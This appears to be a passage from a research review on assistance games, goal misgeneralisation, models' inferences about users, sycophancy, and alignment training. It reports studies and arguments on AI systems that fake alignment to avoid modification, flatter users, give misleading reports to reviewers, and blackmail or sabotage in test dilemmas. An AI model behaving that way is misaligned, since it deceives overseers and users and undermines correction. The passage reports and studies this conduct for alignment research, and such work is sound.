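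Assuming that people are rational can also make an assistant worse. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight simulated humans and tested each assistant with all eight. The worst assistants were those trained with the two simulated humans that had learned to build purely by maximising reward. Those two simulated humans finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) similarly reports that an assistant could be worse than no assistant if it ignored that a person was still learning what she liked.

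Even a perfectly rational human may be unable to correct an assistant that misunderstands why she acts. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a human and a robot that take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The first possible goal is to place the next block at the side. The second is to place one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

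Suppose the human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25. She puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone, so she would certainly do this if she wanted the first shape and would do it half the time if she wanted the second. Its probability for the first shape rises to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4,$$

and it completes the second shape. If she puts a block on top instead, it completes the second shape too. A robot that expects her to choose moves partly for what they tell it can avoid this. Someone who wanted the second shape would do better to put a block on top, which removes all doubt, so a block at the side now points to the first.

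These failures don't mean that the assistant's model of the person has to be perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a small error in the model can cause an arbitrarily large error about what the person wants, but their proof relies on a model error constructed for that purpose. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error about what the person wants grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

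Computation sets a further limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods by which a human and an assistant who play repeatedly can approach at least 63% of the best total reward available to them. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The 63% guarantee holds only if the human follows a prescribed learning method.

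### Whose goal the trained policy pursues

Policies with different aims can earn the same shared reward in training, so the reward that defines success in the training game doesn't determine what a trained policy will aim at elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

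An assistant could go wrong in the same way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. The agent might learn to report either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code designed to fool the engineer.

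In the Minecraft game, every goal was a house from one collection, so an assistant that tries to build what the person wants would earn much the same reward as one that tries to finish the likeliest house. The two might behave differently with someone who wants to build a ruin. If AssistanceZero added a roof to the ruin, its prediction of what the person wanted to build would help to explain why. If it predicted a roof, that would indicate that its model of the goal was wrong. If it correctly predicted no roof but built one anyway, the problem would be in how it chose its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested only new houses from the same collection, so their tests can't distinguish between the two kinds of assistant or between these two errors.

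AssistanceZero's search makes part of its motivation explicit, because the designers wrote the rule that scores actions by the human's expected reward. But after training, the network did just as well on familiar kinds of house with the search switched off, when it chose actions directly without comparing their consequences under the predicted goals. Switching off the search could make a difference with a goal unlike any in training.

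A small change in the reward can also lead an assistant to learn a person's goal without helping the person. In one attempt to improve PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and they warn that this could be dangerous. Such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the correct blocks itself, which would require a good model of the person's goal.

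Researchers may be able to partly predict how a policy's aims carry over to new situations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Its method for predicting the agents' behaviour from their training fits the results well. Researchers could study assistants similarly, by varying the people and goals the assistants train with and then testing them on goals of a different kind.

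## Language models that know what their trainers and users want

An assistance game rewards the assistant according to what the human actually wants. This works when the goal is a house whose plan is stored in the program, but nobody can write down exactly what a person wants from an essay or medical advice. Developers of language models therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second network, called a reward model or preference model, to predict those choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

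A language model's trainers and users are other agents whose goals affect its reward. A fixed policy can satisfy the preferences they share, such as a liking for clear prose, but other preferences vary. One person who asks about a bug wants working code, while another wants to understand the mistake. If the conversation contains clues about which they want, a model that uses them will get better ratings from both. But a rating measures approval, and people sometimes approve of answers that don't give them what they want.

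### The same behaviour with different aims

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider a trained system that has an aim of its own and looks for ways to achieve it. With enough varied training, they argue, such a system will have to contain information about the goal that training rewards. They describe three ways this could happen:

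- **Built in:** training changes the system's own aim until it matches the rewarded goal.
- **Pointed to:** the system learns what the rewarded goal is, as a fact about the world, and aims at whatever that goal turns out to be.
- **Used for other ends:** the system learns the same fact but aims at something else, and pursues the rewarded goal only because that helps.

Suppose developers reward a travel assistant for finding the cheapest flight, and later decide that they care more about low emissions.

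| Relation to the trainers' goal | During training | After the trainers announce their new preference | Once nobody can retrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | Cheapest flight | Cheapest flight, until retrained | The goal it was last trained on |
| Pointed to | Cheapest flight | Lowest emissions | Whatever the trainers want |
| Used for other ends, such as earning commission | Cheapest flight | Lowest emissions | Highest commission |

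All three assistants behave alike in training. The announcement reveals which one has the built-in goal, but not which of the other two serves its trainers and which seeks commission.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the last case with a system that is rewarded in training for reaching corner A of a grid but aims to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its aim and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the remaining three. To reason this way, the system must have an aim that extends beyond the next update to its parameters, know what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

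Different aims can also produce the same behaviour without such planning, as with the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be after researchers moved it.

The considerations that bear on which relation training would favour don't all point to the same outcome. Building the goal in spares the system from working it out each time, but pointing to the goal, or using it for other ends, avoids storing all of it, because the system can look up parts of it in its surroundings. The system might also learn what training rewards before training has changed its aim. Hubinger and colleagues call this analysis speculative.

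Their categories concern the goal that training rewards, which may not be the one the developers intended. If training rewards approval, a model that has fully adopted that goal will seek approval.

### What models infer about their users

To study how a language model uses information about people, researchers must first establish that it has some. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on a version of Llama 2 and read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its hidden state with 94% to 98% accuracy. The users in these conversations were played by language models with assigned attributes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed the conversations and found that a simple classifier given only the users' words was right 91% to 98% of the time. The probes may therefore have picked up little more than the wording, so their accuracy can't establish that the model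 represents its users, although it may still do so.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models what they inferred about the user, so that the study did not depend on assigned attributes. They gave three small open models about 58,000 texts, a mix of real conversations and prompts designed to get around safety training. For each text, they asked multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial and whether the user wanted truth, confirmation or help persuading someone.

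They then compressed the hidden state $h$ into a list of 128 numbers, $v = Ah$, and added it to the hidden state $h'$ of a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation:

$$h'_{\text{new}} = h' + Bv.$$

Training adjusted only $A$ and $B$ to make the second copy answer the questions about the user as the first had. The second copy received no other information about the user, so the 128 numbers had to contain what it needed to answer.

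In Llama-3.1-8B, editing this representation towards a chosen value, such as from male to female, changed 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for a similar edit to the full hidden state and 13% for a random one. The edits were not very precise, since they also changed an average of 37% of answers about other attributes.

Holmov and colleagues also explain why experiments with artificial users can mislead. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes trained on prompts with explicit statements or stereotyped cues scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models inferred from natural conversations.

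Their most important experiment concerned the user's intent. Llama refused 98% of the harmful requests they gave it. When they shifted its representation of the user from adversarial towards benign, it refused only 62% of the same requests. Random edits of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did changing the user's inferred gender.

Llama's information about its user's intent therefore seems to affect what it does, but the edit may have changed more than that information. The directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and hostility were nearly the same, so the edit may have changed a general impression of whether the exchange was safe. Llama's main evidence about intent was the request itself, so the edit could also have made the request seem less harmful. Asking the edited model to judge the request separately from the person making it would help distinguish these explanations.

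Larger models also respond to who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude the names and email addresses of 280 real and invented people and set it four kinds of task in which the user's identity should not have mattered. With well-known AI figures, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, and its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence about its own behaviour was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. In a smaller comparison, 22 of 24 models from several developers also expressed less confidence about their own behaviour to Askell than to ordinary users.

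These effects are mostly small, and they don't show that the models were trying to please anyone. A model might express less confidence to an expert because it infers that she wants a careful answer, or because text addressed to experts tends to be more cautious. The models' written reasoning does little to settle which, since Claude mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials in its main runs. A model's internal activity may be more informative. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has trained networks to describe this activity in words, and the descriptions include traits of the user such as gender.

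### When approval and accuracy come apart

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that both people and preference models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

A simple model shows how this could affect training. Suppose a user states a wrong view, and the rater checks the facts with probability $c$. A rater who checks approves only correct answers. A rater who doesn't check approves every answer that agrees with the user and 40% of answers that correct the user.

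| How often raters check | Approval for agreeing with the mistake | Approval for correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 40% |
| 25% of the time | 75% | 55% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 70% |

Agreeing with a mistake earns more approval than correcting it whenever raters check less than 37.5% of the time. Suppose that half of all raters always check, half never do, and the model can tell from the conversation which kind it is facing. A model that always corrects the mistake gets 70% approval, while one that corrects the raters who check and agrees with the rest gets 100%. The reward therefore favours the second model, even though its better knowledge of people makes it less accurate.

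Actual sycophancy may require much less knowledge. When a user writes "I think the answer is Sydney", a model can agree by repeating the word, without representing what the user wants. In that case, sycophancy is better evidence of what training rewards than of whether the model represents other people's goals. One can test whether a wrong answer reflects ignorance by asking the same question without the user's opinion. If the model then answers correctly, it had the relevant knowledge, and the opinion changed how it used that knowledge.

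However, changing an answer after someone disagrees is not always sycophantic. Suppose a model is 70% sure of A over B, and a user who is right about such questions 80% of the time says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A falls to 37%, so the model should switch. If the user is right only 60% of the time, A remains the better answer, at 61%. Counting how often a model changes its answer does not separate good reasons for changing it from bad ones. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which examines what such counts obscure, cites the argument that training against sycophancy can impair rational updating. Researchers could separate the two by attributing the same opinion to an absent person with the same expertise. The evidence would be equally good, but the user would have less reason to be pleased if the model agreed.

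*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Users want both warmth and accuracy, so a model can give them more of one at the expense of the other.

Reviewers can also approve technical work that doesn't achieve the real goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose reports sometimes convinced reviewers that the systems had accomplished something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Training that rewarded AI systems for a reviewer's approval would reward such reports.

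### Whether knowing human goals makes alignment easier

Alignment here means getting a model to pursue what people want. Pretraining is one reason for optimism about this, because a model that has read a vast amount of human writing has learned a great deal about what people want, including things they would find hard to specify. Further training then only has to connect the model's choices to this knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues thought a system would need a model of the rewarded goal before it could point to that goal, and a language model acquires much of this understanding in pretraining, before feedback training begins.

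The reply is that knowing a goal gives nobody a reason to adopt it. The helper and the hinderer with the boulder had the same estimate of the other agent's goal and differed only in the sign of $\rho$. Pretraining text describes the methods of con artists as well as those of nurses. On Hubinger and colleagues' account, a system that uses its model of the trainers' goal for other ends needs that model just as much as a system that adopts the goal.

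Part of this disagreement is about timing. A system with lasting aims could use knowledge of its trainers' wishes to protect those aims. A model that has only learned to predict text has no obvious aim that extends beyond its next update, so training might connect its choices to human goals before any competing aim develops. Hubinger and colleagues themselves found it unclear when training would encourage lasting aims. This gives reason to expect that training can connect a model's choices to human goals, but only experiments can show how well a given kind of training does so.

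In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds. They tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas that gave them a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of such behaviour. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
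|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because the advice was for people facing their own dilemmas, while in the tests the AI itself had to act. Training on the advice also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment on audits of other situations, so the AI had learned what to do in the test without acquiring a more general aim.

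The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had drafted the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that revision, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of the action alone. The comparison supports this, though the revised answers may have differed from the drafts in other ways.

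They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The models had read different amounts of this material, and reading more could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

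Another result shows that what models know about Claude's views can differ from the views they adopt. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in the test if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It seems to have learned, in part, how a particular character behaves.

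The improvements from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks chosen to discourage harm, so it was not a hard test of whether they would last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, training on documents about aligned AI gave similar results to training on documents about misaligned AI.

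Anthropic's view had become more cautious by December 2026, when Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training can still correct some specific failures across a range of settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods against ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a test they had not been designed for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, which makes them easier to correct than a difference in aims that no existing test detects.

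Evan Hubinger expressed a similar concern in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), describing most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but remaining very worried about future ones. One would expect good behaviour so far whether training had connected models' choices to human goals or had produced models that serve those goals only in familiar situations.

Researchers could run a more direct test with the documents that Kutasov and colleagues used. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described what Claude itself prefers. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each kind, check that both copies know equally well what Anthropic wants, and compare what they do in unfamiliar dilemmas. If both behaved equally well, knowing its trainers' wishes would seem to be enough to guide that model's choices. If only the copy trained on Claude's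 preferences improved, the model would also have needed to learn that those wishes were its own.
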